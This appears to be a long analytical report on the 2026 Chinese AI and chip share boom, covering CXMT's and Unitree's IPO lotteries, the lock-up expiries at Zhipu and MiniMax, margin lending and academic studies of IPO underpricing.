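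The pattern doesn't prove that high valuations caused the fall. The expensive indexes also contain more technology companies, so bad news about technology would have produced much the same table. Valuations also don't explain why the fall began in July, since the shares had been expensive for some time. As late as 6 July, shares in Chinese memory-chip makers were jumping, partly because their South Korean rival SK Hynix was about to list in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026). SK Hynix's offering was about three times the size of CXMT's. Investors evidently didn't regard a huge memory offering as bad for the sector in itself, although SK Hynix was raising its money mainly outside China.

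Chip shares also fell abroad on the day of CXMT's debut. Nvidia fell 5%, while SK Hynix and Samsung fell more than 13%, according to Ang. Ang attributes the falls to advances in Chinese AI, including CXMT's debut and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Investors selling shares in Shanghai to pay for CXMT can't have caused the falls abroad.

CXMT may therefore have hurt other memory makers as a competitor with plenty of new money to expand. This fits the falls in Seoul better than a shortage of cash does, but it applies mainly to late July. Foreign chip shares had recovered by that Friday, while the STAR 50 ended the month down by a quarter. High valuations best explain the size of the fall in Shanghai, though the IPO probably made it worse on a few days.

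On 20 July, the day the payments fell due, the CSRC held meetings with investors and companies on ways to stabilize the market. It promised to support the market's "long-term, stable development". A week later the state newspaper Global Times presented CXMT's listing as a milestone in technological self-sufficiency. These statements show that officials wanted to keep confidence up, but they are not evidence of why shares had fallen.

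### Innolight and Unitree

Innolight fell 5% on its first day in Hong Kong, 30 July, even though Chan counts its offering among the city's largest of the year. Bad timing probably contributed, but Innolight also had much less room for a large first-day gain than CXMT. Its shares already had a market price in Shenzhen, and the company had little reason to sell new ones in Hong Kong at a fifth of that price.

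Unitree rose much further in Shanghai in August, though reports disagree on how far. Chan puts its first-day gain at 460%, while DealStreetAsia gave 629.4%. Chan used the closing price for CXMT, so 460% is probably Unitree's gain at the close and 629.4% its gain at some point during the day. In that case, a winning lot gained about 347,000 yuan by the close, rather than the 474,600 yuan implied by the higher figure.

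By 28 August Unitree's shares had fallen more than 40% from their first-day peak. If that peak was 629.4% above the IPO price of 150.80 yuan, the shares had dropped from about 1,100 yuan to below 660, which would still be up to about four times the IPO price. Only investors who bought at the peak would have taken the full loss.

### Lottery winners and later buyers

The table compares a CXMT lottery winner with people who bought 500 shares on the exchange at different times on the first day. It leaves out trading costs and uses Ang's price of 57.60 yuan for 31 July.

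| How they got 500 CXMT shares | Cost | Gain or loss at the first close | Gain by 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the lottery | 4,330 yuan | +20,170 yuan | +24,470 yuan |
| Bought at the opening price | 24,750 yuan | −250 yuan | +4,050 yuan |
| Bought at the day's high | 27,515 yuan | −3,015 yuan | +1,285 yuan |
| Bought at the close | 24,500 yuan | 0 | +4,300 yuan |

The 31 July price is uncertain. The exchange's newsletter gives CXMT a market value of 3.61 trillion yuan at the end of the month, which implies a share price of about 54 yuan. At that price, someone who bought at the first close was up about 10% instead of 18%, and someone who bought at the high had a small loss. Either way, people who bought at the first close did well in a very bad month for technology shares.

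Investors who bought from the winners also took far more risk. A winner who sold at the first close had risked 4,330 yuan for a week and made 466%. For the buyer of those shares to make the same percentage, CXMT's share price would have to reach 277 yuan. The company would then be worth about 18.5 trillion yuan, more than the whole STAR Market was worth at the end of July.

On the day of the debut, analysts quoted in *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung* (Liu, 2026) thought the stock could more than double if CXMT expanded and AI demand stayed strong. If the price doubled from the first close, the later buyer would make 24,500 yuan on 500 shares, slightly more than the winner made by selling. CXMT would then be worth about 6.6 trillion yuan, roughly 60 times its annual profit at the pace of early 2026.

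If Unitree's shares closed 460% up on their first day, a lottery winner who sold at the close received more than five times the original stake. The buyer paid about 844 yuan a share and, assuming the peak was about 1,100 yuan, had lost more than a fifth of the money by 28 August.

CXMT's free float remained small up to December because no lock-up had ended. In late January 2027, institutions that bought in the IPO can sell another 1.52 billion shares, which will increase the float by about a third. In July 2027, early backers can sell roughly 21 billion more, nearly five times the original float. Most of them could sell well below the first day's closing price and still make a large profit.

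Winning the lottery didn't necessarily make an investor better off in July. The average CXMT applicant owned at least 870,000 yuan of Shanghai shares. If those shares fell as much as the SSE Composite, the applicant lost about 56,000 yuan over the month, more than the average winning account gained from CXMT. If they fell as much as the STAR 50, the loss was about 225,000 yuan.

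## A natural experiment: the lock-up expiries at Zhipu and MiniMax

CXMT has not yet had a large release of shares onto the market, but Zhipu and MiniMax, two AI labs that listed a day apart, have. Zhipu's first lock-up ended on 8 July 2026, when nearly 6% of its shares became tradable, and the price rose about 13%. MiniMax's ended the next day, when almost half of its shares became tradable, and the price fell 18%.

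Economists call this a natural experiment because events, rather than a researcher, gave similar subjects different treatment. If a shortage of tradable shares was holding up both prices, MiniMax should have fallen further than Zhipu, and on those two days it did. By early December, however, Zhipu had lost more of its pre-expiry value than MiniMax.

### Prices from January to December

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
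|---|---|---|
| IPO price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Highest price | HK$2,980 (22 June) | HK$1,330 (March) |
| Close on 2 July | HK$1,754 | HK$356.80 |
| Last close before the expiry | HK$1,610 (7 July) | about HK$363 (8 July) |
| Close on the expiry day | about HK$1,825 (8 July) | about HK$297 (9 July) |
| Low by midday on 22 October | HK$447 | HK$159.10 |
| Close on 3 December | about HK$351 | about HK$132 |

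The approximate prices follow from reported percentage changes and market values.

MiniMax started better than Zhipu. It closed its first day at HK$345, up 109%, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026). It peaked three months before Zhipu, and by 2 July it was back near its first-day close, while Zhipu was still at 15 times its IPO price. The two share prices had therefore moved very differently before either lock-up ended.

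Zhipu's share price also swung widely. It touched HK$1,993 on 29 May and then fell 45% in two weeks, closing at HK$1,097 on 12 June, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). It rose from roughly HK$1,000 to nearly HK$3,000 in six trading days.

### Why Zhipu nearly tripled in June

Few Zhipu shares could change hands in June. The company sold about 43 million shares in its IPO, judging by the HK$5.0 billion it raised. Cornerstone investors, who get a guaranteed allotment in return for accepting a lock-up, held 25.68 million of them. That left a free float of about 17 million shares, or 3.9% of the company. Another estimate is 2.67%, or about 12 million shares. On either figure, trading in less than 4% of Zhipu's shares set the price of the rest.

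Zhipu joined Stock Connect on 8 June, which opened its shares to mainland investors. Over the next two weeks they bought more than HK$5 billion of shares, net of sales, according to 财联社. At the price on 12 June, the whole free float was worth only HK$13 billion to HK$19 billion. Zhipu's market value, including locked-up shares, rose by about HK$840 billion between 12 June and the peak.

财联社 also describes a short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who sold 100 borrowed Zhipu shares at HK$1,097 received HK$109,700, but buying them back at HK$2,400 would have cost HK$240,000. A short seller facing that loss may buy the shares back to limit it, which pushes the price up further.

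The evidence for the short squeeze is much weaker than the evidence for mainland buying. On 22 June short sellers sold 178,900 Zhipu shares for HK$430 million, the most by value since late May. Those figures count only new short sales, not purchases to close old ones, so they don't show that any short seller had to buy shares back. The short sellers received about HK$2,400 a share on average that day, which shows that the HK$2,980 peak was brief.

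Zhipu also had good news. It had just released GLM-5.2 and raised its API prices. On the weekend before the peak, Elon Musk wrote on X that Chinese models might match Anthropic's Fable in the first quarter of 2027, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, replied that it would not take that long.

The timing suggests that the model and the price rise started the surge. Zhipu entered Stock Connect and the Hang Seng Tech Index on the same day, yet it was down more than 13% the following afternoon, according to 鞭牛士's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026). Access to mainland money did not lift the price by itself, but it probably made the rise much larger once investors had a reason to buy.

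MiniMax had joined the index too, but not Stock Connect. Its short sellers received about HK$588 a share on 22 June, 27% above the price on 9 June. Zhipu's price, measured the same way, had more than doubled. But Zhipu had also released the more popular model, so the gap is not good evidence for the effect of mainland buying.

### How many shares came free

Most reports agree that the lock-up on 25.68 million Zhipu shares, all held by cornerstone investors, expired on 8 July. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, gives a total of 446 million shares, which makes the released shares 5.76% of the total. Some reports give 5.83%, which would correspond to a total of about 440 million.

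鞭牛士 gave only 11.99 million shares for Zhipu. The 2.67% estimate implies that almost exactly that many were already trading, so the writer may have confused them with the locked-up shares. The article is also inconsistent. Its headline gives just over 40 million shares for the two companies together, but its text gives more than 100 million for MiniMax alone. The higher Zhipu count is almost certainly right.

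Reports differ more on how many MiniMax shares were unlocked. On 2 July, 第一财经 expected 107 million shares, or 34.25% of the company, to be unlocked. After the lock-up expired, 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) put the number at nearly 146 million, or 46.44%. Chan's figure of 150 million supports the higher count.

Less than 6% of MiniMax's shares were trading before the lock-up expired. The expiry let shareholders sell another 34.25%, which brought the tradable stock to about 40% of the company, at least 6.7 times its earlier size. On the higher count, the multiple was at least 8.7.

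Zhipu's tradable stock grew between 2.5 and 3.2 times, although the shares released were a much smaller part of the whole company than MiniMax's were. The July comparison is therefore between a large increase in supply and a much larger one.

### The two expiry days

Zhipu opened about 3% lower on 8 July and was down nearly 10% at one point before climbing to HK$1,918. 财联社 put the day's gain at 11.34%, but 鲍, in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, put it at more than 13%. The second figure fits better with the closing market value 鲍 gives, HK$813.7 billion, which is about HK$1,825 a share, or 13% above the previous close.

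Extra supply can't push a price up, so something else must have lifted Zhipu's shares, such as relief that few holders were selling. Investors had known the date for months, and many who feared the expiry had probably sold already. The shares had fallen 46% from their June peak by the expiry. A fall on the expiry day measures only the selling that investors did not anticipate.

MiniMax's shares were up 3.75% at midday on 9 July, according to 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026), but closed down 17.98%. Holders could have sold as soon as the market opened, so the expiry alone doesn't explain why the price fell in the afternoon.

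The trading records suggest that early holders were the main sellers. 证券时报 lists the five brokers with the largest net sales that day, led by Morgan Stanley, where some pre-IPO shareholders had recently deposited shares. Together the five sold about 4.1 million more shares than they bought, which is under 3% of the shares just released from lock-up but more than a fifth of those that had been trading before. Short sellers sold only 144,800 shares, down from 635,800 the day before.

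MiniMax fell another 9.68% on 10 July and 17.13% on 13 July, to HK$222.60. Headline writers attributed the whole three-day loss of almost 40% to the lock-up, but on 10 July the company also announced that it was selling new shares at HK$268, and the stock closed that day at about HK$269. Investors had very likely marked the stock down to the price of the new shares, so only the first day's fall is reasonable evidence about the lock-up.

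Hsiao (2026) reports in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* that the company went ahead with its most expensive phase while its share price fell. MiniMax had already spent 77% of the IPO money meant for infrastructure and model research.

Zhipu also announced a share sale on the evening of its own expiry, priced 7% to 13% below the close. By midday the next day, its shares had risen another 15%, to about HK$2,100. They rose even though investors had just learned that two large batches of Zhipu stock would be tradable within a week, so a shortage of shares can't have been the only support for the price.

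### Other differences between the two labs

- **Sellers.** MiniMax's IPO raised about $690 million, enough to account for roughly 33 million shares. At least three-quarters of the 146 million that came free must therefore have belonged to people who invested before the IPO, usually at much lower prices. Zhipu's release included none of them.
- **Promises to hold.** Cornerstone investors with nearly 70% of Zhipu's released shares had publicly said they would keep them. 财联社 gives this as a reason for Zhipu's strength. But more than 80% of MiniMax's cornerstone and earlier holders had made similar statements, and its price still fell. If those holders owned 80% of the released stock, the remaining 29 million shares still exceeded everything that had traded before.
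- **Mainland buyers.** MiniMax gives some of its shares extra votes, and Stock Connect sets stricter conditions for such companies. They include a listing of at least six months and 20 trading days, and an average market value of at least HK$20 billion. MiniMax could not qualify until about 6 August.
- **Products.** Citi cut its target price for MiniMax to HK$533 in July, partly because of a lukewarm response to its M3 model. JPMorgan raised its target for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 because of GLM-5.2.

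Yuan Mei, a research director at the data firm 沙利文捷利, told 证券时报 that Zhipu had a steady channel of mainland money to absorb selling, while MiniMax was in a "liquidity vacuum". That explanation is plausible, but Yuan also attributed the difference to the kinds of shareholder whose lock-ups had ended. Comparing two companies isn't enough to separate these explanations from each other or from the effect of the size of the release. A proper test would need many expiries, which academic studies of earlier listings provide.

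Other companies' lock-ups also expired in July. 上海证券报 reported that 84 companies had listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026. Lock-ups covering HK$201 billion of shares were due to end in July, and HK$873 billion over the second half of the year, 168% more than a year earlier. Zhipu and MiniMax made up about half of the July total. The other expiries may have weighed on both labs' share prices, since investors had many other newly available shares to choose from, but they can't explain why one rose and the other fell.

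The design-software company Manycore (群核科技), which listed in April, is a third case. On 19 October, the lock-up expired on shares equal to 92.64% of the company. The next day its managers promised not to sell for 12 months, but the shares still fell, and by 22 October they had lost more than half their value that month, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). This fits the pattern of a large release followed by a large fall, but Manycore's revenue had grown only 1.5% in the first half, and Hong Kong technology shares were falling at the same time.

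### What happened after July

Zhipu's largest one-day fall of the summer came on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and was not caused by a lock-up expiry. 孙 (2026) reports in *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* that the shares dropped 28.49% to HK$1,107. The main Hong Kong and mainland indexes were also at new lows. Investors in Zhipu's July placing had lost about 30% in under a week.

A rival's model and a weak market lowered Zhipu's share price more in one day than the lock-up expiry lowered MiniMax's. This is some evidence that scarcity was not the main reason for the shares' rise. But a small free float magnifies falls as well as rises, because a few determined sellers can quickly run out of buyers. Zhipu might have fallen less that day if more of its stock had been trading.

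On 18 August Zhipu's shares dropped as low as about HK$1,000, and both Zhipu and MiniMax were down more than 13% during the day, according to 新浪财富汇's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水* (2026). The article attributes the fall to disappointment with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, heavy short selling, the larger free floats and a drop in US stock futures. It should be treated with some caution, because it gives midday prices for 19 August but was published before ten that morning.

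About half of MiniMax's shares could trade by then, compared with roughly an eighth of Zhipu's, including the new shares from July. The two stocks still fell by similar amounts, although the disappointing model was Zhipu's. They should have responded very differently if scarcity were the main influence. A cause common to both, such as falling enthusiasm for AI shares, explains the similar falls better than either lock-up. If MiniMax had joined Stock Connect on schedule, mainland buyers didn't prevent its fall.

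MiniMax dropped below its IPO price on 22 October and closed at HK$160.70. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) pointed to the long wait for a strong new model and a worldwide fall in technology shares. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) added high costs and price cuts by Chinese and American rivals. MiniMax's shares had also fallen in June, when it halved the price of M3.

Zhipu also kept falling. It was down to HK$323.60 on the morning of 20 November, 每日经济新闻 reported. Four days later it rose 15% and then lost the whole gain before lunch, according to the same newspaper's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026).

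By 3 December Zhipu had lost about 78% since the eve of its expiry, and MiniMax about 64%. Zhipu had also lost more as of October, so the difference doesn't depend on one unusual day. Zhipu, which released a small part of its stock, did better than MiniMax for a few days but worse over five months. Scarcity may have inflated Zhipu's price more, leaving it further to fall. Another possible reason is that Zhipu was far more expensive relative to its revenue when competition increased. Both stocks had fallen by about nine-tenths from their peaks by 3 December.

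MiniMax's share price swung sharply in December despite the company's large free float. On 3 December it rose 19% on rumors of a new model, M4. An investment manager told now財經 that short sellers taking profits had probably caused the rise, and saw no clear improvement in the business. The next morning, after M4 was announced, the shares reached HK$195.80, according to now財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026). That was a gain of almost 48%, but the shares closed up only about 17%, 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026) reports, which puts the close at about HK$155, still below the IPO price. Zhipu traded at about HK$400 that morning and also ended the day higher, 东方财富网 reported, while the Hang Seng Index fell 1.17%.

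### The expiries due from January 2027

About 40% of Zhipu's shares, held by employees and others, will start to unlock in January 2027, according to 第一财经. That is roughly 180 million shares, worth about HK$63 billion at the price on 3 December. Only about 60 million shares can trade now, including those from the July placing. If all the locked shares unlocked at once, the number of tradable shares would roughly quadruple, but they will unlock in stages.

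This later release of Zhipu shares will be a better test of scarcity than July's because it is much larger. The most useful comparison will be with MiniMax's share price over the same weeks. If Zhipu falls much further than MiniMax without bad news about its models, the shortage of shares was probably still supporting its price. A small difference would be harder to interpret, since investors know the dates and may already have sold. Any further release of MiniMax shares in the same month would spoil the comparison.

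## Interviews and account data: who bought, and why

Small investors who spoke to journalists in 2026 mostly gave two reasons for wanting technology shares: the likely profit on a new share and belief in Chinese technology. Brokerage records, which cover all investors, show that new accounts peaked in January and borrowing peaked in June. Both were falling in July, when reporters wrote of a frenzy.

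### Quick gains from the lottery

Kevin Chen, a 35-year-old employee of a state-owned company in Shanghai, applied for CXMT shares in July. Chen told Liu that on the mainland "winning an allocation [usually] means making money". Luo Yi, the 60-year-old who applied for 86,000 shares, admitted knowing little about semiconductors.

Past listings support Chen's view. In 2020 Ren reported in the South China Morning Post that all 243 mainland IPOs in the first eight months of that year had risen on their first day, by 126% on average. Bloomberg's *China IPO Frenzy Nets Lucky Few Six Months’ Pay in One Day* (2026) puts the average for 53 listings in 2026 at more than 350%. Bloomberg weighted that average by offering size, so CXMT heavily influences it. Still, people were applying for new shares as a cheap bet long before the AI boom, which mainly increased the gains.

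Stacy Wei, who works in education, won Unitree shares, sold them on the first day and made about 380,000 yuan. On 500 shares, that profit implies a selling price of about 910 yuan each. The money let Wei give up a deposit on one car and buy a better one. Traders call listings this profitable "big fat tickets", and Bloomberg counted seven in 2026 that earned a winner more than 100,000 yuan. But only one in 5,525 of the lots that investors applied for won, and news stories about windfalls tend to feature winners rather than the many applicants who got nothing.

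Wei's reasons for applying for shares at 150.80 yuan don't explain why someone else bought them at 910. Unitree's shares fell by as much as 45% within a week of their debut, according to The Standard's *China robot maker Unitree's post-listing slump sparks bubble fears*. If that fall is measured from the first day's peak of about 1,100 yuan, the buyer of Wei's 500 shares had lost roughly 150,000 yuan.

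### Belief in Chinese technology

*Tech stocks capture China's elderly retail investors amid faith in AI, chips* (Ma, 2026) explains why Fang Yan'an, an investor in his late 70s with more than 30 years of trading experience, bought technology shares. Fang said that governments now treated technology as crucial to global competition and that Beijing had increased its support. He expected research to lead to commercial products and higher earnings for the companies, and planned to hold his shares for a long time.

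Fang also said "Foam is the best bit of a beer" to explain why he chases technology shares as they rise. He evidently saw no conflict between believing in an industry and enjoying a bubble in its shares, so dividing investors into patriots and speculators would be too simple.

Professionals describe similar motives. Wu Yongqiang, a strategist at Bank of East Asia, said in a spring 2026 article carried by Global Neighbours that investors saw American AI shares soaring while Beijing made AI a policy priority. A commentary by the broker Interactive Brokers suggested that patriotism may play a role. The Straits Times' *Unitree IPO 5,526 times subscribed by retail investors* (2026) said that backing from strategic investors probably helped Unitree attract retail investors. Any such effect was small, since only 4% more accounts applied for Unitree than for CXMT.

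CXMT's lottery winners sold at least about half of their shares on the first day. This is better evidence than any of these opinions, and it fits a wish for quick profit much better than long-term belief. The people who bought those shares may have been more like Fang.

### Few alternatives, and the next listing

Interactive Brokers also argued that retail investors had few other places to seek high returns, because the property market was in crisis and China restricts investing abroad. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told 孙 (2026), in *A股年内累计新开2862万户，10个月完成去年一整年开户量！*, that the large number of new accounts was a sign that households were still moving their wealth into shares.

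The property slump is a plausible explanation over several years, but it can't explain the timing. It lasted throughout 2026, yet investors opened 4.9 million accounts in January and only 1.5 million in October. Low interest on bank deposits, another common explanation, can't explain the timing either, or why people would choose AI shares over, say, bank shares with steady dividends.

Some investors wanted to buy in before the next big listing. Zhang's *Unitree's IPO progress spurs stock buying* reports that traders bought shares in Unitree's early backers and business partners as the company moved toward its IPO. Such shares can gain very little from a rise in the company's own value. Suppose a listed backer worth 10 billion yuan owns 2% of a robot maker worth 60 billion. If the robot maker doubled in value, the backer's stake would gain 1.2 billion, which should raise the backer's value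 by only 12%. Traders who pay a premium much larger than that are mostly betting that other traders will pay even more.

### New buyers

A reasonable definition of "frenzy" has three parts: many new buyers, heavy use of borrowed money, and prices out of line with companies' accounts.

The table shows how many A-share accounts investors opened each month. The figures come from 孙 and, for November, 证券时报's *2026年11月A股新开户201.28万户*. The figures for new margin accounts, which let investors borrow from a broker, run to July and come from 中国经济周刊's *增超76%！两融新开户，最新数据出炉* (2026) and 金融界's *A股2026年累计新开户2281.67万，同比增长超50%* (2026).

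| 2026 | New A-share accounts | New margin accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.92 million | 191,000 |
| February | 2.52 million | 117,000 |
| March | 4.60 million | 171,000 |
| April | 2.49 million | 150,000 |
| May | 2.77 million | 153,000 |
| June | 2.86 million | 179,000 |
| July | 2.66 million | 139,000 |
| August | 2.40 million | – |
| September | 1.91 million | – |
| October | 1.50 million | – |
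| November | 2.01 million | – |

By October, investors had opened more accounts than in all of 2025, and individuals had opened over 99% of them, so the year as a whole passes this part of the test. July is less clear because openings were 35% higher than a year earlier but 7% lower than in June. They fell again in August, when Unitree listed.

The newcomers of the first half joined a market in which 68% of A-shares fell and the median share lost 15%, according to 每日经济新闻's *上交所最新披露！上半年A股新开2016.13万户，同比增长60%* (2026). The average share still gained 8%, because 392 shares at least doubled.

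Very few of these new investors could have applied for CXMT or Unitree, because the STAR Market's 2019 rules require two years of trading experience. The roughly 9.5 million accounts that applied in each lottery and the 30 million accounts opened in 2026 therefore belong to mostly separate groups. A beginner who wanted AI shares had to buy a fund or choose companies on other boards.

The number of new accounts also overstates the number of new investors. Investors had about 426 million A-share accounts at the end of October, but Bloomberg puts the number of retail investors at roughly 250 million, so many people have more than one account. This makes it hard to compare July 2026 with earlier booms. The Star's *Millions of Chinese investors rushed into July's stock market rally* (2020) reported 2.4 million new investors in July 2020, the most since the market peak of June 2015. The figure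 for July 2026 is similar, at 2.66 million, but it counts new accounts rather than new investors.

Fund flows give little sign of a rush into AI in particular. Exchange-traded stock funds took in a net 477.8 billion yuan in July, and most of it went to funds that track broad indexes, according to 中国证券报's *超260万户，A股7月新开户数据出炉* (2026). In October they took in more than 360 billion. Tian thinks households were switching from picking shares to buying funds, but the totals can't confirm this because they include institutions' money.

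### Borrowed money

In a margin loan, a broker lends an investor money to buy shares and holds the investor's account as security. These loans reached a record 3.01 trillion yuan on 25 June. The table compares 2026 with the bubble of 2015, using figures from 中国经济周刊, 证券时报 (*A股新纪录，两融余额首次突破3万亿元*, 2026), 王 (*融资余额单月下降超4000亿，这一轮杠杆降到了哪一步*, 2026) and 孙.

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in margin loans | 2.27 trillion yuan (18 June) | 3.01 trillion yuan (25 June) |
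| Margin balance as a share of tradable market value | 4.27% (18 June) | 2.85% (30 June) |
| Margin trading as a share of turnover | More than 22% at its highest | About 10% (23 June) |
| Fall in loans in July | 709 billion yuan | 408 billion yuan |
| Fall from the peak | 58% by early September | 22% by the end of October |

Borrowing was larger in yuan than in 2015 but much smaller relative to the size of the market. The official 2015 figures also leave out a lot of lending by unregulated firms and trusts, so the real gap relative to market size was wider.

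Much of the borrowing went into technology, a concentration that the whole-market figures don't show. 王 (2026) reports in *复盘2026年上半年两融市场* that investors bought a net 270 billion yuan of electronics shares on credit in the first half and reduced their borrowing against carmakers and property companies. Innolight had the largest margin balance of any company, at 43.8 billion yuan.

When prices fell in July, borrowers sold a net 203 billion yuan of computer hardware and chip shares, accounting for half of the month's total drop in loans. Even after that, loans against software shares equaled 4.63% of the value of those companies' tradable shares, higher than the ratio for the whole market at the 2015 peak.

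Regulators had already tightened the lending rules. Since 19 January, investors have had to put up security worth 100% of a new loan, up from 80%. An investor who puts up 1 million yuan in cash can now borrow at most 1 million yuan, down from 1.25 million.

Brokers track the value of an account as a percentage of its debt, and usually treat about 140% as the danger level. The average at the end of June was 296%, so the average account was safe, but investors who had borrowed heavily to buy chip shares were at risk. For example, an investor with 2 million yuan of shares, half of it borrowed, has a ratio of 200%. If the shares fell as much as the STAR 50 did in July, the ratio would drop to 148%, and a slightly worse month could force a sale.

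Forced sales made the 2015 crash so destructive because each one lowered prices and pushed more borrowers toward forced sales of their own. In July 2026, staff at several securities firms reported more demands for collateral but no wave of forced selling. These firms earn interest on margin loans, so they have a reason to play down the risk, but the slower fall in lending supports their account.

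The decline continued into the autumn. Yicai Global's *China’s Margin Trading, Securities Lending Balance Drops Over USD93 Billion* reports that borrowers cut their electronics positions by nearly 212 billion yuan between the start of July and 27 October, partly because they worried about the returns on AI investment. Investors had large margin loans in June, especially on technology shares, but by the time CXMT listed they were repaying them quickly.

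### Prices and accounts

Share prices were high by almost any measure, though the degree varied by company. At the end of July, CXMT traded at 128 times its profit over the previous twelve months, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Based on the annualized profit CXMT expected for the first half of 2026, the multiple was about 34, which an investor could defend despite the swings in memory prices.

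The share prices of the AI processor designers are harder to defend. In December 2025, soon after they listed, Moore Threads traded at 123 times its annual sales and MetaX at roughly 50 times, compared with 34 for Nvidia, according to Interactive Brokers. Nvidia also keeps much of its revenue as profit, while both Chinese companies were losing money, so the gap was even wider relative to earnings.

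One popular sign of excess, a high price per share, means less than it seems to, because it depends on how many shares a company has issued and doesn't measure the company's total value. In April 2026, for example, Yuanjie Semiconductor briefly overtook the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai as the most expensive A-share.

The word "frenzy" best fits June 2026. New accounts were up 74% from a year earlier, and margin loans hit a record three days after Zhipu's share price peaked. In July, the month of the headlines, prices were still high relative to accounts, but investors were opening fewer accounts and cutting their debts. Their remaining enthusiasm was mostly for buying new shares at the IPO price, which was fairly sensible.

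### Volatility and missing institutions

In spring 2026, several outlets reported Bloomberg's finding that newly listed Chinese AI companies were among the most volatile large stocks in Asia. The Star's *China’s new AI stocks drive volatility in Asia* (2026), a reprint from 2 April, cites "Bloomberg calculations" showing that half of the ten most volatile companies worth more than $10 billion were recent AI listings. GMT Eight's *Narrative Drives Everything* (2026) repeated the result the same day without crediting Bloomberg for it, so the two articles are one piece of evidence.

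Bloomberg used 90-day annualized volatility, which is the standard deviation of a share's daily price changes over 90 days multiplied by about 16, the square root of the number of trading days in a year. A share whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 6% has an annualized volatility of about 95%.

Zhipu and MiniMax had been listed for less than 90 days, so any such figure for them covered their whole time on the market. New shares tend to swing while investors work out what they are worth, so part of the result may be due to the shares being new rather than to AI. Even so, the swings were very large. In March the gap between the day's high and low averaged about 14 percentage points at MiniMax and 13 at Zhipu, compared with 3.6 at Alibaba.

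GMT Eight blames the volatility on a lack of institutional investors. Institutions owned about 13% of the five most volatile companies on average, compared with roughly 50% of Tencent and Alibaba. At MiniMax, institutions that must report their holdings owned 9.3%, and GMT Eight assigns the rest to "retail or non-reportable investors".

Less than 6% of MiniMax's shares could trade at the time, so this can't mean that small investors owned nine-tenths of the company. Founders, employees and early backers held most of it under lock-up. The ownership figures also don't show who did the trading. Ren's 2020 article put the retail share of mainland trading at about 70%, but that figure is old and doesn't cover Hong Kong, where both labs are listed.

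A shortage of tradable shares probably explains more of the spring volatility than a shortage of institutions does, but not all of it. MiniMax fell 52.9% in the two weeks to 12 June (Caixin, *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near*, 2026), when few of its shares could trade. But its price was still swinging sharply in December, when about half of its shares could trade.

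## Academic studies: what earlier listings lead one to expect

The four companies followed so far are too few to show how new shares usually behave. Economists have studied thousands of earlier IPOs, and the average results give some idea of what lottery winners and later buyers can expect. They are a weaker guide to Zhipu or MiniMax, because mainland rules kept loss-making companies off the market until 2019.

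### Why new shares jump on the first day

Qian, Ritter and Shao (2024), in *Initial Public Offerings Chinese Style*, studied 4,724 mainland IPOs from 1990 to 2021 and found an average first-day gain of 172%, compared with 17.5% in the United States and 40.5% in Hong Kong. When a daily limit held a price back, they measured the gain up to the first close that the limit did not affect.

The oldest explanation is that regulators kept IPO prices too low. Tian (2011), in *Regulatory underpricing*, applied a model of supply and demand to 1,377 IPOs from 1992 to 2004 and blamed the government's pricing rules for most of the first-day jump in price. For much of that time, a company could charge no more than 15 to 20 times its annual profit per share. If investors thought a company was worth 50 times its profit but its shares had to be sold at 20 times, the price would rise 150% as soon as trading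 began.

Tian's average gain of 247% may be too high. Qian and colleagues found lower averages of 169%, 138% and 90% for three periods that together cover almost the same years. The studies perhaps differ because they treat a few extreme early listings differently.

The table shows how gains changed with the pricing rules, using figures from Qian and colleagues.

| Listings | Cap on the IPO price | IPOs | Average first-day gain |
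|---|---|---|---|
| All boards, July 2009 to November 2012 | None | 883 | 36% |
| All boards, June 2014 to December 2018 | About 23 times annual profit | 1,061 | 315% |
| Shanghai main board, 2019 and 2020 | About 23 times annual profit | 143 | 171% |
| STAR Market, 2019 and 2020 | None | 215 | 160% |

Gains were far larger under the 2014 cap than in the years before it, when prices were not capped. Qian and colleagues estimated that caps added about 45 percentage points to gains, after allowing for the year, the industry, investor demand and the company's finances. *How regulatory changes affect IPO underpricing in China* (2009) reports that the part of the gain due to regulation disappeared once underwriters helped set the price.

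The STAR Market doesn't fit this explanation. It opened without a cap, and its companies sold shares at an average of 67 times annual profit, three times the main board's multiple. Their shares still rose almost as much on the first day.

Other rules may have kept STAR prices down. Underwriters there have to buy and hold some of the shares they sell, which gives them a reason to set a low price. Until September 2021 they also had to discard at least the highest 10% of institutions' bids (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *The Impacts of Registration Regime Implementation on IPO Pricing Efficiency*). After the exchanges reduced this to at most 3%, IPO prices rose and first-day gains shrank.

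Deng and colleagues studied 452 STAR listings from July 2019 to August 2022. The average first-day gain was 147% and the median 111%. Their regression explained less than 4% of the variation in first-day gains between companies, so an applicant could expect a gain but could hardly predict its size.

Buyers may also pay too much on the first day. *What comprises IPO initial returns* separates the two causes by comparing the prices of newly listed Chinese shares with values estimated from similar companies. Suppose a company sells shares at 10 yuan, they are worth 16 based on similar companies, and they close the first day at 25. Of the 15-yuan gain, 6 yuan comes from the low IPO price and 9 from overpaying. The study found strong evidence of overpaying. CXMT's gain probably had both causes, but measuring each would require agreement on what a memory maker is worth when memory prices are unusually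 high.

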